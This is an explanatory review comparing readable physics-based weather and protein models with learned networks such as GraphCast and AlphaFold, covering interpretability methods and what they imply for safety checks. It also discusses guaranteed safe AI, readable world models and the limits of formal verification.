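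The features a sparse autoencoder finds can change when it is retrained. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five autoencoders on 205 cyclones, all trained on the same GraphCast layer and differing only in their random starting points. Each autoencoder found features that followed cyclones, but the features differed, and the best feature's typical F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. Information about a storm's position, strength and pressure pattern was spread over several features, some of which overlapped. A "cyclone feature" therefore depends partly on the autoencoder, unlike the temperature variable in a weather code, which is the same for every reader.

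### Changing a feature

A feature that is active in cyclones might not affect the model's forecasts of them. To test this, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied the cyclone feature by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. Larger factors made the storm stronger and smaller ones made it weaker. The storm's path stayed roughly the same, and it still died out over land. Only the largest factor produced a runaway, unphysical storm.

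They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed the balance of forces in a real hurricane:

*g* × slope = *v*²/*r* + *f v*

The slope is that of a surface of equal pressure, which dips towards the eye. *v* is the wind speed around the eye, *r* the distance from it, *g* gravity, and *f* the effect of the Earth's rotation. At Ida's latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the eye requires the surface to drop by about 5.5 metres per kilometre. At 60 metres per second the drop must be about 7.8, so a wind 20% stronger needs a slope 42% steeper. A feature that only raised the wind would break this rule. For moderate factors, the altered storms followed it closely, which suggests that the feature represents a storm as a whole. MacMillan and Ouellette mention another possibility, that GraphCast's later layers correct whatever the change disturbs.

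GraphCast makes fast-growing hurricanes too weak, and such features could be used to correct this. In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) tested two of them on seven storms. One is active where air rises strongly in storms (convection), and the other where low-level air spins (vorticity). Setting either feature to its normal storm-free level reduced the forecast drop in central pressure by about 3 hectopascals, while doing the same to control features that were active about as often reduced it by less than 0.1. Strengthening the convection feature cut the error in central pressure by a median of 51%.

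That 51% comes from picking the best feature strength for each storm after the event. When Gu and Last chose the strength for each storm from the other six, the convection feature made forecasts worse, with a median error of 7.4 hectopascals against 6.4 for the unaltered model. The vorticity feature still reduced the error, to 2.5. Adding the average error of the other six storms to the forecast pressure did slightly better, at 2.3, without using the network's internals. Gu and Last point out that this correction changes only one reported number, whereas a feature changes the whole storm consistently. The errors are also measured against ERA5, whose central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hectopascals too high, so a smaller error doesn't mean that the forecast came close to the real storm.

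The same study also found a few features in GraphCast that are unrelated to the weather. They are active at the same mesh nodes even when the researchers rotate the whole atmosphere around the globe. Removing one of them raised the two-day error in the 500-hectopascal height by 19%, while removing an ordinary feature with similar coverage made almost no difference. Part of GraphCast's skill therefore depends on a component that corresponds to nothing in the atmosphere, which makes the network harder to read as physics. Gu and Last suspect that this feature helps carry information between regions, but a first test of a related idea found no sign of this.

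The results for air pollution are harder to interpret. Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, examined a version of Microsoft's Aurora that forecasts pollutants. Removing its most prominent feature changed forecast surface ozone by an average of 0.84 parts per billion (ppb), and by up to 24 ppb in single grid cells. It also changed the forecasts of every other pollutant, in patterns that followed coastlines and large-scale winds more than any chemical process.

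### Watching a forecast take shape

Researchers can also examine what a network would forecast if it stopped early. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) did this for GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, a model with a much coarser grid. The decoder can't use the states from early layers directly, because the network represents the same information differently from layer to layer. So for each layer, they trained a simple conversion into the form the decoder expects, then used the decoder to produce a weather map.

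All three models work from coarse to fine. In an example forecast by GraphCast, the first rounds changed the 500-hectopascal height by up to about 30 metres in broad, smooth patches, and the last ones added fine corrections of up to about 4 metres. Large weather systems kept a realistic balance between wind and pressure at every stage, but smaller ones reached it only in the later layers. GraphCast's encoder and decoder produced a rough forecast even with all 16 rounds skipped. For most quantities, its squared error was 30% to 70% of the error from assuming unchanged weather.

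Halfway through its steps, a physics-based code has computed the weather at the halfway time, whereas GraphCast halfway through its rounds has a rough draft of the weather six hours ahead. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that from the eighth layer on, the leading cyclone feature fitted the storm's position six hours later better than its present position. Reading the layers in order therefore shows how the network refines its forecast, not how the storm moved.

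### Features in protein networks

In biology, most of this work has been on protein language models, which are trained on sequences alone, typically to predict hidden residues. *InterPLM* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to one such model, ESM-2. The model's individual neurons also mix unrelated concepts, but the autoencoders' features are easier to interpret, and thousands of them correspond to binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains.

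A later autoencoder, for the much larger model ESMC, has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at each residue. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents wrote a description of every feature. The agents assigned 3,096 features to structural motifs, 2,984 to sites that bind other molecules and 1,189 to catalysis, the speeding up of chemical reactions. It would be hard for a team of biologists to label so many by hand. But a plausible description of where a feature is active may still be wrong, so anyone relying on it would have to test it on other proteins.

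These models predict residues, so their features show what information the network has about a protein, but not how a folding network turns that information into a shape. Other researchers have started to apply sparse autoencoders to structure predictors. The AlphaFold 2 paper gives the clearest view of a structure being built, using a method much like the one Beylich's team later used for weather. Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module to predict a shape after each of the 48 Evoformer blocks in all four passes, which gives 192 snapshots per protein. For one large membrane protein, the network reached the final layout within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the COVID-19 virus, it first rearranged parts of the chain over many blocks. The snapshots show when AlphaFold reached a shape, but not which of its learned patterns led to it.

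### Parts of a computation

A set of features cannot replace the network, because their sum only approximates the network's internal state. MacMillan and Ouellette had to add the difference back at every step for GraphCast to work normally. In the deepest parts of Aurora, Hu and colleagues' features accounted for only about 78% of the variation. Most of this work on GraphCast covers only the nodes, although the network also passes information along the edges of the mesh.

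The features also lack explicit rules that connect them. A person can see that the cyclone feature is active south of Louisiana, but not the formula that made it active or what the next layer does with it. Mengaldo, in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, distinguishes what information a model used from how it used it. He considers a full explanation of how impractical today, because it would need every relationship among the model's variables and parameters. He also warns that common methods for identifying what information a model used can give unreliable explanations, and different ones for the same prediction.

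### What each kind of model lets a person find out

Suppose again that a forecast is three degrees too cold over a snowfield at dawn. With ECMWF's code, a forecaster may be able to trace the error to one routine, such as radiation. GraphCast has no radiation routine. Decoding its layers might show the round in which the error appeared, but not a reason that someone could check against instruments. If the fault lies in the starting state, GraphCast is arguably easier to investigate. Researchers can calculate directly which starting values mattered most, and the model runs fast enough that they can rerun it hundreds of times with altered starting weather.

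Deciding what to change is harder in a learned model than in a physics-based code. ECMWF's developers could find and rewrite the rule that dropped showers straight to the ground. GraphCast's developers can change the training data or the loss, but retraining may shift all 36.7 million parameters, and nobody can list in advance what else will change. Adjusting a feature is more precise, but developers have no physical basis for choosing how much to adjust it. When Gu and Last multiplied the convection feature by 2.5, the pressure error fell by 71% for Hurricane Ida but rose by 164% for Typhoon Haishen. Haishen needs a smaller factor than Ida, and nobody has yet explained why. Kessler's rain threshold also suits some clouds and not others, but the physics of droplets explains that difference.

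Whether a model obeys a law is the question on which a code has the clearest advantage. Nitric oxide destroys ozone, and a chemical code computes the rate as

rate = *k* × [NO] × [O₃]

where the brackets are concentrations. The rate falls to zero as the ozone runs out, so a reader can see that this reaction will never make ozone negative, provided the time steps are short enough. Hu and colleagues tested Aurora by adding 5 ppb of nitrogen oxides everywhere in the starting state. After 12 hours, ozone had fallen in 89% of surface cells, which is broadly the right response, but in some cells it had fallen below zero. They note that negative ozone is at least easy to spot, and that combinations of pollutants can be impossible even when every value is positive.

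Tests like this one can show that a network breaks a law, but passing them shows only that it obeyed the law in the cases tried. The same is true of the tests on altered versions of Ida, and of those in which networks left ATP in a binding pocket after researchers had changed the residues holding it there. A force field includes the charges of the new residues automatically. Obeying the law does not make a model accurate, however. Simulations with a fully readable force field often drift away from the true structure, while Aurora's developers report that it matched or beat the European physics-based pollution forecast on 76% of their targets.

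Readability matters less for knowing when to distrust a forecast. Someone reading the IFS code can learn that its rain formula comes from simulations of drizzling stratocumulus, and so be wary of it in other clouds, but can't learn from the code whether a particular day's forecast is bad. Forecasters judge that from the spread of an ensemble, and GenCast's spread is about as informative as that of ECMWF's ensemble. For proteins, the learned model may even have an advantage, because AlphaFold's confidence score is right on average for ordinary chains, while a single folding simulation has no comparable built-in score.

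Both kinds of warning come from the model's own output and can fail on unfamiliar cases, as AlphaFold 3's high confidence in some of the altered binding sites showed. A feature might eventually provide a separate signal. Gu and Last propose testing whether a feature's activity near a storm predicts how much they should strengthen it for that storm, but haven't done so yet.

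## Do these cases show that a readable world model must be less accurate?

Networks that nobody can read have been more accurate than weather codes and force fields, which people can read. This does not by itself show that readability made the older models less accurate, that the same would happen in other subjects, or that a developer who insists on a readable world model will get a less accurate one.

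Readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can't predict better than the best model of any kind. But it may predict equally well, or so nearly as well that the difference doesn't matter. Developers also never have the best model of either kind, because their data are limited and their search is imperfect, so what matters is how much accuracy they lose in practice by requiring a readable model.

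The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also treats the size of the loss as important. Its researchers considered rewarding an AI during training for having internal parts that match familiar concepts, such as diamonds and robbers. They replied that their argument about gradient descent and science applies here too, because a developer who forced an AI to use human concepts could lose to a rival who didn't. They accepted that the proposal might work in practice if the loss were fairly small and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous kind of system, but they wanted a method that doesn't need such an agreement.

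ARC's researchers would rather change the reporter, the part of the AI in Christiano and colleagues' vault example that answers people's questions. If training the reporter takes a tenth as much computation as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's computation raises the total by only about 9%, whereas forcing the predictor to use human concepts could make all of its reasoning less efficient. To justify a readable predictor on ARC's terms, someone would have to show that any incomprehensible model has a comprehensible counterpart that performs as well. HRES and UNRES are plainly not such counterparts to GraphCast and AlphaFold. Better readable models might exist, though, since nobody built HRES or UNRES by searching for the readable model that best fits the data.

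### The cost of not learning from data

GraphCast is harder to read than HRES, but it also learned from 39 years of weather, while people wrote most of HRES from theory and then tuned some of its constants. Separating these two differences would take a third model, as readable as HRES and fitted to the same data as GraphCast. The gap would then split into two parts:

total gap = (error of HRES − error of fitted readable model) + (error of fitted readable model − error of GraphCast)

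The first bracket is the error added by not learning, and the second is the error added by readability. If the three errors were 10, 8 and 7.5, readability would account for only 0.5 of the total gap of 2.5. No group seems to have built a good fitted readable model for global weather or for protein structure, so the real split is unknown.

There are signs that physics-based models lose a lot of accuracy by not learning from data. A simple statistical correction may have closed more than half of the gap between ECMWF's ensemble and WeatherNext 2 on record heat, and a similar correction could remove much of GraphDOP's one-day lead on temperature. These corrections remove recurring biases but can't move a misplaced storm, so they would probably remove less of GraphCast's lead on large pressure patterns.

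NeuralGCM, which keeps the equations of motion and learns the rest, is competitive with GraphCast. Using the equations of motion therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, and most of the accuracy gap between physics-based and learned models probably comes from the formulas for clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes. Those formulas may fall short because people have to be able to read them, or because they were fitted to too little data.

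For proteins, adding contacts and fragments from other sources nearly doubled UNRES's score without any change to its force field. Much of its gap to AlphaFold 2 therefore comes from missing information. But neural networks supplied part of that information, so the higher score doesn't show how much a readable model could have learned from the same structures on its own.

### When both models learn

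Statisticians have long compared the accuracy of readable and unreadable models fitted to the same data, and their conclusions differ. Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) compared decision trees with random forests. A decision tree is a chain of simple questions, such as whether a patient is over 60, that ends in a prediction. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, each fitted to a random sample of the data. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and that researchers should aim for accuracy first and then examine the model to find out, for example, which variables matter.

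In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that models must be less accurate to be interpretable. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to commit another crime. A computer search found a short list of rules that anyone can read and challenge, and the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. They predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three.

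Rudin argues that a limited dataset usually allows many different models of nearly the same accuracy, and that at least one of them is then likely to be readable. Breiman had also noticed that many models can fit equally well, but he concluded that if several readable ones give different explanations, reading one of them doesn't reveal which explanation is true.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different kinds of data. In a table of defendants, each column already has a meaning and the outcome is hard to predict, so a complex model has little room to improve on a simple one. GraphCast's input is hundreds of millions of weather values, and AlphaFold's is a table of related sequences. The useful quantities in such data are combinations that nobody has named in advance. Rudin argues that raw data do not rule out readable models, and cites image networks that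 classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples. But a network still computes how similar the parts are, so a reader can see what was compared but cannot check how the similarity was measured.

### Deadlines and archives

A weather code also has to finish in time to be useful. HRES takes about an hour, which limits how fine its grid can be, while GraphCast did most of its computing during training. Some of the code's disadvantage therefore comes from its deadline. Pangu-Weather's lead equals roughly four to six years of past progress in forecasting, during which the computing power used for forecasts grew about 7 to 18 times. Better observations and formulas also contributed to that progress, so the code would need an even larger increase to catch up through computation alone.

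For a centre that runs forecasts every day, GraphCast still needs less computing than HRES when its training is counted. Training took four weeks on 32 chips, or about 21,500 chip-hours. HRES needs about 1,000 node-hours for one round of assimilation and forecasting, so the training equals roughly 22 rounds if a chip-hour and a node-hour are similar amounts of computing. They aren't the same, but the difference would have to be enormous to change the result. People checking an AI's plan for safety may have more time than a weather centre. If a factory is due to adopt the plan next month, they can let a slow simulation run for a week.

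The two fields also had unusually good archives. Weather forecasting had ERA5, and protein structure prediction had a public archive of structures that took about fifty years of laboratory work to build. Where examples are scarcer, the networks' lead shrinks or disappears. At CASP16, learned models of RNA and DNA were usually no better than older approaches, and Boltz-2 did worse than simulation on molecular glues.

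When there are few examples, restricting a model to a readable form can even make it more accurate. Johannes Kepler had data on only six planets when he found that the square of a planet's period, in years, equals the cube of its distance from the Sun, measured in Earth's distances. The rule gives periods of 84 years for Uranus and 165 for Neptune, both close to the true values, and neither planet had been discovered at the time. A network with thousands of parameters could have fitted the six planets perfectly and still predicted almost any period for a seventh.

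A readable rule can also be inaccurate. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode proposed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in astronomical units, follow the rule 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ. The rule predicted 19.6 for Uranus, close to the actual 19.2, but 38.8 for Neptune, which is at 30.1. Kepler's rule follows from the law of gravity, while the Titius–Bode rule has no accepted physical explanation.

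Scarce data don't always favour readable models either, because many subjects with little data also lack known laws from which to build one. *AI and World Models* argues that a world model used to control an AI must cover the social world as well as the physical one, since many of the harms are social. We have no equations for how people will react to a rumour that are comparable to the force fields used to model proteins.

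### Programs written by AI systems

People wrote the weather codes and force fields by hand over decades, and language models can now write programs and try thousands of variants. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe a Google system called ERA that does this. A language model writes a program for a task that a computer can score, such as forecasting hospital admissions. ERA runs and scores the program, then asks the model to improve it. Each new version joins a growing tree, and ERA chooses which program to revise next by calculating

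priority = rank + (1/number of programs) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this program)

The rank puts a program's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and a program's visits count the program itself and all its descendants. Suppose there are 100 programs and 400 visits. A program ranked 0.95 with 19 visits has a priority of 0.95 + 0.01 × 20/20, or 0.96. A program ranked 0.90 that hasn't been revised has one visit and a priority of 0.90 + 0.01 × 20/2, or 1.00, so ERA revises that one. This keeps the search from revising only one promising line of programs, which may have stopped improving.

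ERA forecast weekly COVID-19 admissions for 52 US states and territories, up to three weeks ahead. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates the benchmark, an ensemble of forecasts from dozens of expert teams. On the weighted interval score, which grades a range of forecasts much as the CRPS does, ERA averaged 26 over the 2024–25 season, compared with 29 for the ensemble (lower is better). In a separate three-week test, 14 of ERA's forecasting strategies beat the ensemble. ERA used the data available on 1 May 2025, when the season was nearly over. Health agencies often revise their counts, so ERA may have had more accurate figures than the teams that forecast live.

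A model written as a program can still be hard to understand. One of ERA's successful forecasters combines a formula based on recent weeks with an estimate of how many people each patient infects, and an epidemiologist could check both. Another uses gradient boosting, which adds up a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and a person would learn very little from reading them all.

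ERA's work on general forecasting comes closer to measuring how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable. The benchmark, GIFT-Eval, has 28 datasets from seven subject areas. When ERA could write a separate program for each dataset with any standard tools, it mostly chose gradient boosting and mixtures of models, and it beat every entry on the May 2025 leaderboard, including large neural networks. Aygün and colleagues then had it write one program for all the datasets with only basic tools. That program forecasts a base level, a trend, a seasonal cycle and the effects of dates, subtracts each in turn, and then corrects what is left. It was highly competitive with the leaderboard, so a program that people can follow kept most of the accuracy.

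A reader can also find faults in the simpler program. Its list of holidays covers only the United States, Germany, China, Britain, Canada and Australia. Someone forecasting electricity demand in India can see that it will miss Diwali and can add the date.

Better language models write better programs. On a flu forecasting task, the best score was 93.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.7 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, where lower is better. The accuracy lost by keeping a model readable may therefore shrink as AI systems improve, although the neural networks it is compared with may improve too. Aygün and colleagues list the small-scale formulas in weather codes as an example of the software they mean, but they didn't run any tests on a weather code. They also distinguish improving a prediction from discovering causes, which a good score doesn't require.

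Other researchers have had AI systems write whole world models. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to play ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In one game, clicking a square changes its colour to the next in a fixed order, and sometimes changes its neighbours' colours too. The system writes a Python program to predict the result of each action, checks the program against every move so far, and rewrites it when a prediction is wrong. It then uses the program to search for a series of moves that should win.

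The system also has to decide what to try next. For each combination of object, action and circumstances, it calculates

priority = 1 − (count of most common result) / (1 + number of tries)

An action the program has never tried scores 1. One that has given the same result nine times out of nine scores 0.1, and one that has given two different results five times each scores about 0.55. Mixed results matter because, in games with no randomness, they mean the program has overlooked a cause.

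With this system, Claude's efficiency score, measured against humans, rose from 1.5% to 78.4% on the 25 public games, and it finished 20 of them. Without uncertainty tracking, it scored 58.2% and finished 12. The increase doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because the full system also had an explicit way to test ideas and plan ahead. A comparison with an unreadable simulator using the same planner would be fairer.

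Another experiment by Courtis and colleagues gives direct evidence that a tidy program can be less accurate. They gave the same recorded moves from one game to several versions of the system, each with different rules for organising its program. The version that had to write separate rules for each type of object predicted new moves worst, though it used more text on average. Many effects in the game depend on several objects at once. The most accurate version kept a record for each object but worked out their interactions together. ECMWF's developers face a similar difficulty when they choose an order for their separate routines.

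These games are small, have a fixed set of possible states and contain no chance. Courtis and colleagues say that random or continuous worlds would need significant extensions. A program that matches every past move may also be wrong about an object the player hasn't met. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, expects explicit programs to remain limited. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He would happily use explicit software wherever it does perform better, but he says that machine learning will remain better at some tasks and people will still have to deal with their risks. ERA's forecasting results are some evidence against his view, though the weather and protein results still support it.

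### What a safety check needs from a model

A model used to rule out harm should be judged by its largest possible error rather than its average accuracy. Suppose a crane must stop when the wind exceeds 20 metres per second. A network is usually wrong by 1, but on one day in 1,000 it underestimates the wind in a storm by 15, so its RMSE is about 1.1. A readable code has an RMSE of 2 and a proven maximum error of 6. The network has the lower RMSE, but only the code can guarantee that work is safe when the forecast is 13, because the wind can't exceed 19. To keep that guarantee, the crane must stop whenever the code's forecast is above 14, including on many days when work would have been safe.

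*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues propose by distinguishing soundness from completeness. The model has to be sound, meaning that everything it claims is true, but it needn't be complete, meaning that it can derive every truth. For example, a model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50 can be right without predicting the temperature. Where people are unsure even of the probabilities, the model can allow for a range of them. The trade-off that Dalrymple and colleagues concede then makes the model's claims vaguer.

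A system could use an unreadable network to propose actions and a cautious readable model only to reject dangerous ones. The loss from readability would then be the share of good plans that the cautious model rejects unnecessarily. The weather and protein scores don't measure this share. A readable model that is 10% less accurate than the network might reject almost no good plans or nearly all of them, depending on how close the plans come to the safety limit.

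Physics-based codes don't provide proven bounds today. In the tests on record heat, the actual temperature exceeded every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble far more often than it exceeded every forecast from WeatherNext 2, a neural network. WeatherNext 2's highest forecast would therefore have been the safer upper limit.

A useful bound doesn't always require a readable model either. Engineers can collect a network's errors on 1,000 past days and use the tenth largest as a margin. If conditions stay the same, a new error will exceed the margin about 1% of the time. *AI and World Models* puts too little weight on this kind of evidence. It describes a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin, and argues that passing 120 tests shows only that those 120 answers are right. But if someone picked the 120 tests at random from the questions users ask,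 a program that fails more than 2.5% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

The paper's argument is stronger when the questions change, because past errors are then a poor guide to new ones. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume the questions will change, since powerful AI will create situations without precedent. The versions of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones show the danger of relying on past errors, because their average scores gave no sign that they would fail on Category 5 storms.

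People can examine a readable model's formulas before such a case occurs and ask whether the assumptions behind them still hold, as they can for a rain formula whose constants come from one kind of cloud. This helps only if the formula describes the real cause, which the Titius–Bode rule doesn't, and if someone notices that an assumption has failed.

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI therefore don't rely on the model alone. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches to a more cautious controller when they disagree. Under one such design, the verifier has to prove only that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety a couple of steps ahead, rather than that the main controller will always be safe. If a model is wrong with probability 0.001 per step, the guarantee over 1,000 steps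 is weak, but over ten steps it is still 99%. Short horizons make an imperfect model much more useful as long as the situation remains recoverable, which is the case for a plane that can return to level flight but not for a pathogen that has been released.

### How much of the world can people model?

All of this assumes that people can write a sound model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts it because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules. Even with the rules, a program would need detailed data on the starting state of whatever it simulates. In Dickson's example, engineers verified that the Perseverance rover's landing software would run as designed, but not that the rover would land successfully on Mars. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very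 simple cell, and predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating far more.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments under *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He argues that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everyday phenomena, that engineers have formal models for fluids, materials and circuits, and that AI systems will soon make formal proofs much easier to produce. His main point is that people can design new systems to be provably safe instead of having to verify every existing one.

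The other commenters disagreed about how well the levels of physics connect. One argued that each step from particles up to fluids and solids is an approximation whose errors people understand. Another replied that these approximations vary by application and that scientists mostly rely on measurements at the higher level. This commenter wrote that nobody could use quantum theory alone to predict the forms that ice takes under pressure.

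Protein folding so far supports the second view. The underlying physics is known, but force fields only approximate it, and a small error in one can unfold a simulated protein. The same commenter added that engineers often handle such gaps by building in margins large enough that the effects they can't model don't matter.

Margins and careful design work best for things that people build. *AI and World Models* points out that a railway keeps a locomotive on its track, so nobody has to prove that it is safe in streets and fields. Omohundro's advice could make locks, chips and power stations easier to verify in the same way. It doesn't help with the atmosphere or the human body, which people have to model as they are.
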